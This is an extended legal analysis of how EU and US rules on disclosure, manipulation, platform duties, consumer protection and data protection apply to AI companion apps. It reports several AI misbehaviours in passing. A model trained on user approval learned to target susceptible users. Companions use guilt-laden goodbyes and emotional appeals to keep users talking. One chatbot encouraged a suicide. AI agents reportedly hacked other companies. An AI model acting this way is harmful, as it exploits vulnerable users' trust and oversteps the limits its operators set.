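Suppose a user tells her companion app "I'm fine, really," and the app infers that she is upset and replies sympathetically. If she typed the message, Article 50(3) does not apply. If she said it aloud and the app detected sadness in her voice, the company must have told her that it analyses her emotions. If the app converted her speech to text and examined only the words, the logic of the definition suggests that no notice is due.

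One open question is whether "emotion" includes mood. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices unclear on this. Those guidelines also exclude emotions inferred from written text. The more recent draft suggests that mood counts, since it lists a smartwatch "mood monitor" as emotion recognition.

The other question is whether the system is intended to infer emotions. Some voice models process sound directly and may answer a sad-sounding user more gently without producing a label such as "sad". Their provider could argue that inferring emotions is not the system's purpose. The European Commission says only that companions with voice or video calls might, in certain cases, be intended for emotion recognition. A reviewer should therefore look at how the company describes the feature. The provider's argument would be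 hard to sustain if an advertisement promised that the companion "hears how you feel".

Until the high-risk duties for emotion recognition begin in December 2027, the notice is the AI Act's main obligation specific to a companion's analysis of vocal emotion. It can be short, because Article 50(3) does not require the company to explain why it analyses emotions, though data protection law may.

### What the US states require

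The state laws use several different triggers.

| Law | When the company must disclose | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | When a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion was human | "misled to believe" |
| New York Article 47 | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and again during long ones | "at least every three hours" |
| Maine's 2025 chatbot law | When a business uses a chatbot that could pass for a human in dealings with consumers | "mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" |
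| Utah HB 452 (2025) | For mental health chatbots: before first use, after more than a week away, and whenever the user asks | "within the previous seven days" |

California's general rule is the closest to the EU's exception for obvious AI, but it requires notice only if a reasonable person would be misled, whereas the EU requires notice unless the provider can show that the AI is obvious. An app with "AI" in its name and on every screen may therefore not have to notify its adult users in California. However, the state requires separate notices for users the operator knows to be minors.

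Maine's law also depends on deception, but it covers chatbots used in trade generally, not just companions. Utah's HB 452 applies to chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe do so. A separate Utah law requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it when clearly asked.

New York's rule applies whatever the user believes, so even someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for two years must be told again that it is not human. The three-hour reminder will rarely appear, however. It is aimed at very long sessions and does little for people who check in briefly throughout the day. Someone who opens the app nine times in a day, for 70 minutes in total, would see one notice and no reminder. Even the average Character.AI user, at a reported 93 minutes a day, would not reach the threshold.

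The consequences also differ. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. California lets users who have suffered an injury sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### What the example app needs

The example app could meet most of these rules with one message, "You're talking to an AI, not a person." In the EU, the message should be simple enough for a 15-year-old to understand, and the app should show it beside the text box at the start of each session and speak it at the start of each voice call. The app also needs some form of reminder during long or emotional conversations. In New York, the company must show the message at the start of the day's first conversation and repeat it after three hours of continuous use.

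California's law requires less for adults. Adult users named the character themselves, so a reasonable person probably would not mistake it for a human. The result would be the same in Maine. Utah's mental health law would apply only if the app seemed to offer therapy, for example through an advertisement about "treating your anxiety".

In the EU, the company should treat a user's question "Do you really miss me?" as a question about the companion's nature, and the reply should make clear that the companion is an AI. The goodbye line about hoping for more time together is harder to deal with, because a label does not change the line's effect on someone who is trying to leave. The European Commission also states that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful under the rest of the Act.

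### Do notices reduce attachment?

A notice is clearly useful to someone who has mistaken a bot on a dating site for a human. The case for notices on companion apps is weaker, because users typically know that the app is an AI and grow attached anyway.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) cites work by Smith, Bradbury and Karney, who call this combination of knowledge and attachment "dual consciousness". *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a similar tension in users who understand that a chatbot is programmed but still attribute intentions to it.

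When the companion app Soulmate closed, most of the users in a 2024 study by Banks, summarised in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold*, described the shutdown as a death. They also tried to save their companions by recreating them on other platforms, which nobody would attempt with a human friend. They evidently knew their companions were software and grieved anyway, so it is hard to see what a banner reading "This is an AI" would have added.

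Linnea Laestadius, who studies health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argue more broadly against mandatory reminders in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to expect such reminders to significantly reduce risks for people who "knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation".

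They also see two ways reminders could backfire. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human, so reminding them of this could encourage them to reveal more. Michigan State University (2026) reports that this may deepen their dependence. A reminder could also sadden an isolated person by pointing out that the one who seems to be listening does not exist. Campos-Castillo mentions a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The example shows how seriously some users take the gap between themselves and the companion, but it does not show that a reminder contributed to the death.

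These hypotheses are plausible, but they are not experimental results, and a small experiment gives some reason to doubt the first. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes how Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two chatbots, one introduced as a human and the other as a chatbot. Participants disclosed more to the supposed human, so labels can affect how much people reveal.

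The two findings may be compatible. Laban's participants were meeting a new conversation partner, and some may have believed they were talking to a person. Companion users have chosen an AI, often after deciding they would rather not confide in a human. The experiment had only 22 participants and did not repeat its reminders, so it cannot show how seeing the same notice every evening for a year would affect someone.

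Researchers also disagree about timing. Tech Policy Press' *Why simple bot transparency won't protect users from AI companion* suggests that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, so that they don't interrupt the rest of the experience. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, proposes reminders during emotionally charged exchanges and argues that disclosure may need to be combined with limits on how the chatbot behaves. Paragraph 40 of the EU guidelines also lists emotional distress among the situations that call for reminders.

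Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about those moments. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, they warn that a reminder could worsen the distress of a user who turned to the chatbot out of loneliness, and might do less harm in a calmer conversation. A company that followed the guidelines closely could hurt the users the guidelines single out for protection if the researchers are right. But if they are wrong, waiting for a calmer moment would withhold the reminder when the user's judgement is most at risk.

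Laestadius calls finding the best way to remind people that they are talking to an AI "a critical research priority". A company that makes AI companions could do much of this research itself by randomly assigning adults to receive reminders on a fixed schedule, during emotional conversations or only at the start of a session, and following them for several months. It would have to ask users about loneliness and distress as well as measure time spent, because otherwise a reminder that shortened sessions by making lonely people feel worse would look like a success.

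## Testing a design against the AI Act's ban on manipulation and exploitation

A companion can display every notice that Article 50 requires and still be illegal in the EU, because Article 5 of the AI Act limits how an AI system may influence people. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits harmful manipulation and deception of anyone. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

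Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. As under Article 50, the limit is the higher figure, or the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises.

The most detailed interpretation of both prohibitions is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, but authorities and courts are likely to find them persuasive, according to a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are high.

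### The conditions

| | Article 5(1)(a): manipulation | Article 5(1)(b): exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Act | Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it | The same |
| 2. Means | The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
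| 3. Distortion | The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have | The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour |
| 4. Harm | The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | The same |

Article 5 prohibits a practice only if it meets all four conditions in the relevant column. A plausible causal link must also connect the technique or exploitation to the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm.

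Any companion available in the EU meets the first condition, and so does a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but that exemption would not cover an A/B test of a clingier goodbye message on paying customers. The duty to comply continues throughout the product's life, so a reviewer should repeat this legal test when the company retrains the model.

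### Manipulation that nobody intended

Subliminal techniques use stimuli that people do not consciously notice, such as images shown too briefly to register. They are unlikely to be a problem in a text-based companion, where manipulative and deceptive techniques matter more.

The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as techniques that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. Despite the word "purposefully", paragraph 69 of the Commission's February 2025 text extends the prohibition to systems that manipulate people without any human intending them to. According to the Commission, this could happen because the training data contains many examples of manipulation, or because the model learns that manipulation earns good ratings from people.

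The second possibility closely matches the experiment in which a model trained on simulated users' approval learned to identify the susceptible ones. A provider whose model learned to plead with departing users could not defend itself just by showing that no employee wrote the pleas. Its defence would be stronger if the behaviour was "merely incidental" and it had taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A company that trains on user reactions and never checks the resulting model for manipulation would struggle to show that it had taken such steps.

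A provider can breach the ban even if users know they are talking to software, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot control or resist.

Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and undermining their free choice. A companion's claim that "I missed you all day" may be an example, since there is little reason to think the software missed anyone. The Commission does not discuss such claims. It says visible labels reduce the risk of deception, but adds in a footnote that deceptive techniques may still have significant effects despite a notice. A provider could argue that the user knows she is taking part in a fiction, but that argument is weaker if she cancels an evening with friends because she believes the companion would be hurt.

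The Commission also counts dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm. A provider might argue that Article 5 applies only to what an AI system does, and that a fixed daily reward is ordinary software. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a reward that every user gets at midnight, but much less so if a model decides who gets the reward and when.

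### Which vulnerabilities count

Article 5(1)(b) protects only people whose vulnerability results from one of three things:

- **Age.** This covers everyone under 18, and older people who may have reduced cognitive capacity or struggle with complex technology.
- **Disability.** This includes long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments.
- **A specific social or economic situation.** Examples include extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. Temporary unemployment, heavy debt or migration status may also count.

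The European Commission explains in paragraph 109 that loneliness is not specific to a social or economic situation because it "may be experienced by any person". A companion that targets a lonely 35-year-old therefore does not breach Article 5(1)(b) on that ground alone. If she also has long-term depression, she may be protected because of a disability, but the companion would breach the article only if it exploited that vulnerability.

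The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may fall under Article 5(1)(a). An authority would then also have to prove that the companion used a manipulative or deceptive technique and that this appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. Evidence that the company aimed its advertising at lonely people would be relevant but not enough.

The guidelines are much more protective of children. The Commission considers them particularly prone to forming attachments to AI systems, and therefore more susceptible to manipulation and addictive behaviour. One of its examples is a game that uses AI to analyse how each child plays and creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive use.

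### When influence distorts behaviour

All design influences behaviour, but Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the influence substantially reduces a person's ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. Borrowing from EU consumer law, the European Commission says an authority has to prove only that the technique is likely to change people's behaviour, not that it has done so.

Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they may look at a specific individual instead. That option suits AI companions, because a product with long-term memory might leave most users unaffected but put heavy pressure on the few who have told it they fear being abandoned.

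Under paragraph 84, the effects on behaviour need not have fully materialised, as long as there is "sufficient indication" that they are likely or that the system is capable of producing them. An authority can draw on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life. It can also act before the harm occurs, and the Commission mentions addiction-like behaviour as a case where harm may come later.

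The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that leads certain users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no appropriate precautions, the chatbot would be illegal even though the provider meant to improve their health.

A breach of Article 5(1)(b) is easier to show because the provision does not mention impaired decisions. The Commission reasons that children and other protected groups already have less capacity to make informed decisions and defend themselves. The design must still substantially affect their behaviour.

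### What makes harm significant

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The European Commission's example of psychological harm, in paragraph 88, is a companion app that imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence users' feelings and opinions. Users become "emotionally dependent on the service", which encourages addiction-like behaviour and could lead to significant harm such as suicidal behaviour or risks to other people.

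The Act does not define "significant", and paragraph 92 offers several factors instead:

- how severe the harm is, including harms that occur together;
- the context and the cumulative effect of repeated actions;
- the intensity of the harm and how many people it affects;
- how vulnerable those people are;
- how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible.

Short-lived, reversible harm may count for less unless it happens often. One late night with a companion is unlikely to be significant, but a month of insomnia might be. The Commission mentions insomnia as a physical consequence of addictive design.

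The Commission says that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant, so a large number of users cannot make up for trivial effects on each of them. If a feature wastes one minute of each user's time and has ten million users, it does not meet the test merely because the lost time adds up to 19 years.

The Commission says that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children, and recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and potential for significant harm. This is in tension with its general advice to interpret the prohibitions narrowly. A reasonable way to follow both is to apply the legal conditions strictly but require less certainty about the harm when the users are children.

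### Showing that the design caused the harm

The causal link need only be plausible. The European Commission also tells authorities to ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate measures to prevent it. Its suggested measures include explaining how the system works and what its limits are, giving users control, complying with other relevant laws and following industry standards. A companion provider could show that it tested whether new versions put pressure on users who try to leave, and that it made notifications easy to switch off.

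Companies are not responsible for harm from outside factors that they could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The Commission gives the example of someone who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider does not know about.

This defence is weaker for a companion than for most software. Users tell companions about their break-ups, insomnia and suicidal thoughts. A provider that uses this information to personalise replies would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the user's distress.

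### Where legitimate engagement ends

Two passages in the guidelines help to separate legitimate engagement from exploitation. Paragraph 116, on children, includes the example of a human-like AI system that simulates emotional responses in a way that fosters "unhealthy emotional attachment", manipulates the time children spend with it and distorts their understanding of human relationships. The European Commission says this may hamper their social and emotional development and lead to anxiety and dependency.

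The guidelines then distinguish such "deliberate addictive and exploitative design features" from the pursuit of engagement, which is legitimate if the company respects individual autonomy and children's safety and the design does not lead to significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) covers effects as well as objectives, and it takes precedence over the guidelines. A company could therefore still breach the ban without intending to exploit anyone, despite the word "deliberate" in the guidelines.

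The other passage, paragraph 134 in section 3.5, gives an example of a companion that falls outside the prohibitions. Its human-like design and affective computing (technology that detects or simulates emotion) make it more appealing and increase user engagement. It remains outside Article 5 as long as it does not engage in "other manipulative or deceptive practices" in a way reasonably likely to cause serious psychological, physical or other harm, including "unhealthy attachment and dependency".

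This example confirms that a human-like companion can raise engagement without breaching Article 5, but it offers companies only limited reassurance. The Commission lists it among systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, not among its examples of lawful persuasion, which involves openness about the influence and respect for the person's choice. The companion therefore passes because of its likely effects, and a similar design with worse effects could fail. The companion may also breach other EU laws, some of which have no threshold of significant harm.

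Most real companions fall somewhere between the app that makes people dependent and the one that merely makes them engaged. The guidelines leave several things undefined:

- **Unhealthy attachment.** The Commission gives no test for it. Missing a companion during a week's holiday could be a sign of dependency or of ordinary affection.
- **Dependency without further harm.** Paragraph 88 presents dependency as a route to harms such as suicidal behaviour, while paragraph 134 lists it alongside serious harms. It is therefore unclear whether an adult suffers significant harm if he wants to cut down and can't, but still sleeps, works and sees his friends.
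- **The comparison.** A companion might leave someone better off than having no one to talk to, but worse off than the same companion without pleading goodbyes. The guidelines do not say which comparison matters. The second fits the causal test better, since the law asks what the technique did.
- **The number of people affected.** A design might help 95% of users and seriously harm 1%. Article 5(1)(a) can apply to harm to a single person, but the guidelines do not explain how to weigh the benefits to everyone else.

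No amount of daily use is automatically illegal. Two hours a day would be a reason to investigate, but would not by itself meet any of the ban's conditions.

### Harm that builds up slowly

Critics argue that the prohibition will rarely prevent the harm companions are most likely to cause. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers significant harm that accumulates over time, but thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from long, manipulative exchanges with chatbots. A chatbot could reinforce someone's negative emotions for months or years through "seemingly insignificant conversations", contributing to a decline in their mental health. His main concern is chatbots that offer therapy, but the argument applies equally to companions.

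Suppose a woman complains every evening that her friends neglect her, and her AI companion always agrees. After six months, she no longer answers their calls. Each reply was sympathetic, and none told her to do anything dangerous. This would be a much harder case than some that Krook describes, such as that of a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself, because the Commission plainly regards encouraging self-harm as significantly harmful.

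Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that legislators did not write Article 5 with relationships between people and conversational AI in mind, and asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would address dependency in minors more directly. It would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

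The European Commission's guidelines partly address this criticism. They list cumulative effects among the factors for judging whether harm is significant, and recognise that psychological harm may build up without being immediately apparent. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm, and an authority can act before the harm occurs. In theory, the woman's six months of conversations could qualify.

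That answer settles what the prohibition can cover, and Krook largely concedes the point, but an authority might still struggle to prove its case. She might have drifted away from her friends anyway, and her conversations would not show what would have happened with a less agreeable companion. Comparing large groups of users given different versions of the app would be far more informative. Usually only the company can run that comparison, although authorities have the power to demand documents.

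There is also a case for keeping the threshold high. Article 5 bans a product outright and carries the largest fines in the Act, so under a looser test, overuse by a few people could lead to a ban on a companion that many others value. Consumer law can deal with less serious manipulation. Krook's criticism is strongest on the question of evidence. The prohibition covers slow harm but does not require companies to monitor for it, so they may never collect the data that would reveal it.

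### The example app's goodbye message

The example app's line about hoping for a little more time together probably does not breach either prohibition on its own, but it could form part of a case against the app as a whole.

**For an adult**, the relevant prohibition is Article 5(1)(a). The app meets the first condition because it is on the EU market. Whether it meets the second is arguable. The message appeals to guilt just as the user is leaving, and an internal test showing that the company chose it to lengthen sessions would be strong evidence of manipulation. The company could answer that a human friend might say the same thing and that closing the app takes one tap.

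The case is weaker on the third condition. In the goodbye experiment, the most similar type of message delayed adults by about half a minute. Some people evidently did something they otherwise would not have done, but such a short delay is poor evidence that their ability to decide was substantially reduced. The delay also falls well short of significant harm, since even someone who said goodbye nine times a day would lose less than five minutes.

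The result could change if the message were part of a more persistent pattern. Suppose a student tells the app several nights a week that she must sleep because she has exams. The app answers with increasingly emotional appeals because these have kept her talking before, then sends a notification the next morning saying it felt abandoned. She deletes the app, reinstalls it and continues to lose sleep for two months.

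An authority could now plausibly argue that every condition is met. The model has learned a manipulative technique, she repeatedly stays after deciding to leave, and her insomnia is frequent and prolonged. The company could also have foreseen the harm from her messages. The authority would still have to show that the appeals contributed to her insomnia, since exams can also keep people awake. Evidence that similar users slept more after neutral goodbyes would help considerably.

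If the user is 15, a reviewer should apply both prohibitions, because age is a protected vulnerability and the message may exploit a teenager's greater tendency to become attached. Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority would not have to show that the message impaired an informed decision. The threshold for harm is also lower, and the Commission names children's dependency on a service as a psychological harm.

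The company has a technical argument against using Article 5(1)(b), because the example app sends the same kind of message to everyone. In paragraph 125, the European Commission says that Article 5(1)(a) should take precedence if the exploitation works regardless of people's specific vulnerabilities. The Commission would still expect the authority to consider the particular effects on children and the harm they are likely to suffer. The argument would fail if the app adapted its appeals to teenagers or the company aimed the feature at them.

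One mild goodbye message is still unlikely to cause a 15-year-old significant harm, and the experiment provides no data on teenagers. But the app also remembers personal details and starts conversations through notifications. If a teenager stayed up with it most nights and withdrew from friends, the case would closely resemble the Commission's example of a human-like system that fosters unhealthy attachment. The company would have a strong reason to act before anyone proved harm, and it could start by giving every user a neutral goodbye.

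### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

No authority appears to have publicly announced a case under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by early December 2026. The lack of cases is weak evidence that companions comply. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), no formal action over any prohibited practice had been reported as of April, and national authorities would not gain their powers to check products and impose fines until August. Paul, Weiss dates the penalty rules themselves to August 2025.

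The first prominent test of the AI Act's enforcement concerns hacking rather than manipulation or exploitation. The Commission's AI Office is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Replika is the best-known companion to be fined in the EU, and Italy imposed the fine under data protection law.

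The July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) and the maximum fine unchanged. It added two prohibitions, one on AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material.

The new prohibitions matter for companions that send pictures. A provider may be liable even if it never intended the app to produce prohibited material, if the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the app lacks reasonable safeguards. For instance, if users can upload a photograph to give their character a face, the provider must guard against someone using a classmate's photograph to obtain nude images.

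The amendment also gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office would therefore bring any case over a companion inside a very large social network, even if the companion ran on another company's model.

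## Applying EU platform, consumer and data protection law to engagement features

The AI Act bans manipulation only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Three older EU laws can apply to engagement features that fall below this threshold. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online intermediaries, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers from unfair selling, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what a company may do with users' conversations. In autumn 2026, the European Commission proposed two more laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which explicitly address addictive design.

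### Platform, search engine or neither

The DSA covers services that transmit or store information their users supply. An *online platform* stores information at a user's request and makes it available to the public. An *online search engine* lets people search, in principle, all websites. Neither definition fits a private conversation with a chatbot, because nobody else sees it and the company's model generates the replies. A companion that offers only private chats may still be a hosting service, since it stores what users tell it. Hosting services have much lighter duties, such as letting people report illegal content.

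Character.AI lets users create characters and publish them for strangers to talk to. The company stores each character's name, description and greeting and shows them to the public, which very probably makes it an online platform. It is less clear how far the platform rules apply to the conversations. Character.AI could argue that its platform duties cover only the character's public page, because its own model writes the replies. A regulator could answer that characters exist only for conversation and that the creator's description shapes every reply. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but no EU court appears to have ruled on the question.

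ChatGPT came under the DSA's strictest rules because it searches the web. The European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and it must meet the additional duties by January 2027. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reports 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function.

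The status of ordinary chat under the DSA is unsettled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people experience ChatGPT through its chat function, which does not necessarily search anything. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" of the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess chat's risks too, including the risks to someone who confides in ChatGPT every night and never looks anything up.

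| Service | Likely status under the DSA | Article 28 duties towards minors | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example app | Hosting service at most | No | No |
| Character.AI | Online platform, at least for published characters | Yes | Only if the Commission designates it as very large |
| ChatGPT | Very large online search engine; chat function unsettled | No, because Article 28 covers only platforms | From January 2027 |
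| My AI in Snapchat | Feature of a very large online platform | Yes | Yes |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026), a campaign group, wants the Commission to clarify that the DSA applies to all chatbots, and to add "online chatbots" as a category when it reviews the Act in 2027. A new category would be the cleaner solution, because ChatGPT came within the rules through its web search, which has little to do with why people become attached to a chatbot.

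### Protecting minors under Article 28

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. A company that knows children use its service cannot avoid this duty just by stating in its terms and conditions that the service is for adults. The article also bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

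Companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt, unless the Commission has designated their service as very large. A companion start-up could therefore host thousands of user-made characters without having to comply.

The Commission published guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025. They are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies. Several recommendations bear on companions:

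- Chatbots built into a platform should not switch on automatically, and the platform should not encourage minors to use them.
- The platform should warn minors that talking to a chatbot differs from talking to a person, and that its answers may be wrong.
- Push notifications, autoplay, read receipts and "streaks" (rewards for using the app on consecutive days) should be off by default.
- Platforms should not expose minors to persuasive features aimed mainly at engagement, such as notifications timed to regain their attention.

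The guidelines' advice on chatbots assumes that the chatbot is an extra feature, like My AI in Snapchat. This advice is hard to apply to Character.AI, which offers little besides chatbots and so can hardly avoid encouraging people to use them. The advice on notifications and rewards applies to it easily. The European Commission (2026) said in a reply to Parliament that it planned to evaluate the guidelines that year.

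The example app falls outside Article 28 because its characters are private. If the company added a public gallery where users could share their characters, at least that part of the service would become a platform. The company should then turn off notifications such as "Are you nervous?" by default for its 15-year-old users, unless it was small enough to be exempt.

### Systemic risks on the largest services

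Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design and use, at least once a year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being, and the Act's recitals mention interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Article 35 requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, such as redesigning a feature, testing algorithms or adding parental controls.

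These duties partly fill the gap that Krook identified in the AI Act, which prohibits slow harm without requiring companies to look for it. Under the DSA, the Commission can find a breach if a company failed to investigate a foreseeable risk or did too little about it, and does not have to prove that a feature made a particular person ill. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and very large services must also undergo yearly independent audits.

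If the duties extend to ChatGPT's chat function, OpenAI will have to assess whether features such as memory and training on users' approval encourage dependency. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that OpenAI must account for its advertising system, since it announced shortly before the designation that advertisers could place ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

Few specialised companions are close to the threshold. Character.AI said in 2025 that it had about 20 million monthly users worldwide, less than half the number required in the EU alone. The example app is smaller. The DSA reserves these duties for services large enough to affect society as a whole, although each case of dependency is just as serious on a small service.

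### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission does not appear to have brought an addictive-design case against a companion. Its cases against social networks are the nearest precedent.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act (DSA). It criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, which chooses the videos each user sees. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's reasoning that constantly rewarding users with new content could push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it.

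TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them. The maximum fine would be about $11 billion if its parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in sales it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

Meta received similar preliminary findings on 10 July. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reports that the company must change key features of Instagram and Facebook or face a fine that could reach billions of euros. Six per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue is almost $10 billion.

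In July, the Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok on the protection of minors. On 6 November, it issued more on what it calls the "rabbit hole effect". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the November findings concern repeated recommendations of videos similar to those a user has watched. Someone who lingers on videos about sadness or isolation may receive a long sequence of them. The Commission believes that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk or do enough to reduce it.

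The November case is the closest to companions because the harm comes from a sequence of videos. One video about loneliness is harmless to most people. Similarly, each sympathetic reply seemed harmless to the woman whose companion's replies supported her belief, over six months, that her friends neglected her. A companion like hers poses the same kind of risk as the feed, and possibly a greater one, because it generates each reply for one person.

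All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can examine the Commission's evidence and respond. The Commission appears to have made no final decision on addictive design by early December 2026. A final decision would bind only TikTok or Meta, but it would show other companies what the Commission counts as evidence of compulsive use. A companion company can already measure night-time use and how often people open its app.

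### What consumer law adds for adults

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to any business that deals with consumers in the EU, however small, and protects adults as well as children. It bans practices that mislead or pressure people into a *transactional decision* they would not otherwise have made, such as buying, paying or cancelling. An authority only has to show that the practice is likely to have that effect on the average consumer, not that it caused significant harm or misled anyone.

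The directive applies easily to some features of companion apps. Its list of practices that are always unfair includes describing a product as free when the consumer has to pay for it. HiWaifu's small-print limits on its free features could break that rule.

The directive's provisions on aggressive practices are more relevant to emotional design. They cover undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to pressure a person in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Authorities must consider whether the company exploited a misfortune or circumstance it knew about that was grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and whether there were disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract.

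Suppose a man tells his AI companion that his wife has died, and that night it says it could comfort him properly if he bought the premium plan. Grief is not among the vulnerabilities the AI Act covers, but consumer law allows an authority to take his grief into account because the company's software had that information and used it to make a sale.

The law is less certain when a feature takes up users' time but nobody pays. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission interprets "transactional decision" broadly enough to include continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed. Staying in a conversation could also count, but that guidance is not binding either.

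BEUC considers the directive too weak for digital services because it rests on an outdated paradigm. The criticism is fair for companions, because rules suited to a shop that misleads a customer about a price are awkward to apply to a relationship that changes someone's habits over a year. National authorities also share enforcement, so a company may face action in one country but not in another.

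The example app's goodbye message is a weak case under the directive, since the delay is short and the message doesn't sell anything. The same message would be much riskier on the cancellation screen. An adult who taps "cancel subscription" is exercising a contractual right, and a character that begs her to reconsider puts pressure on that decision.

### How Italy used data protection law against Replika

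In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The Garante was concerned about children and emotionally fragile people. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block those who said they were under 18.

The authority announced a €5 million fine in May 2025. BEUC's report gives three grounds:

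- **No legal basis.** Under the GDPR, a company needs a recognised reason for each use of personal data, such as consent or the need to perform a contract. Luka had not identified one.
- **An inadequate privacy policy.** Users could not tell properly what the company did with their data and why.
- **Insufficient age checks.** Luka said that children could not use Replika, but had no effective way to keep them out.

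The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka uses personal data to develop and train the model behind Replika, and does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026. The investigation could matter more than the fine for engagement-driven design, because a company that trains a model on users' reactions needs a legal basis for doing so.

The GDPR can restrict engagement features through the data they use. A user who mentions a job interview to get advice has not necessarily agreed that the company may use that information to bring her back to the app. The rules are stricter for information about health, religion or sex life, which a company will usually need explicit consent to use. However, the fine did not punish Replika for making people attached, and a rival with the same character and notifications but better data protection documentation might have avoided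 it.

BEUC doubts that consent works well in such intimate conversations, particularly for vulnerable users. One practical problem is that people agree to the terms when they sign up, long before they know what they will confide.

The company behind the example app should therefore record a purpose and a legal basis for each use of the app's long-term memory, and treat personalised notifications separately from the conversation. It also needs to know its users' ages, because where an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. A 15-year-old can consent alone in France, where the age is 15, but not in Germany, where it is 16.

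### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

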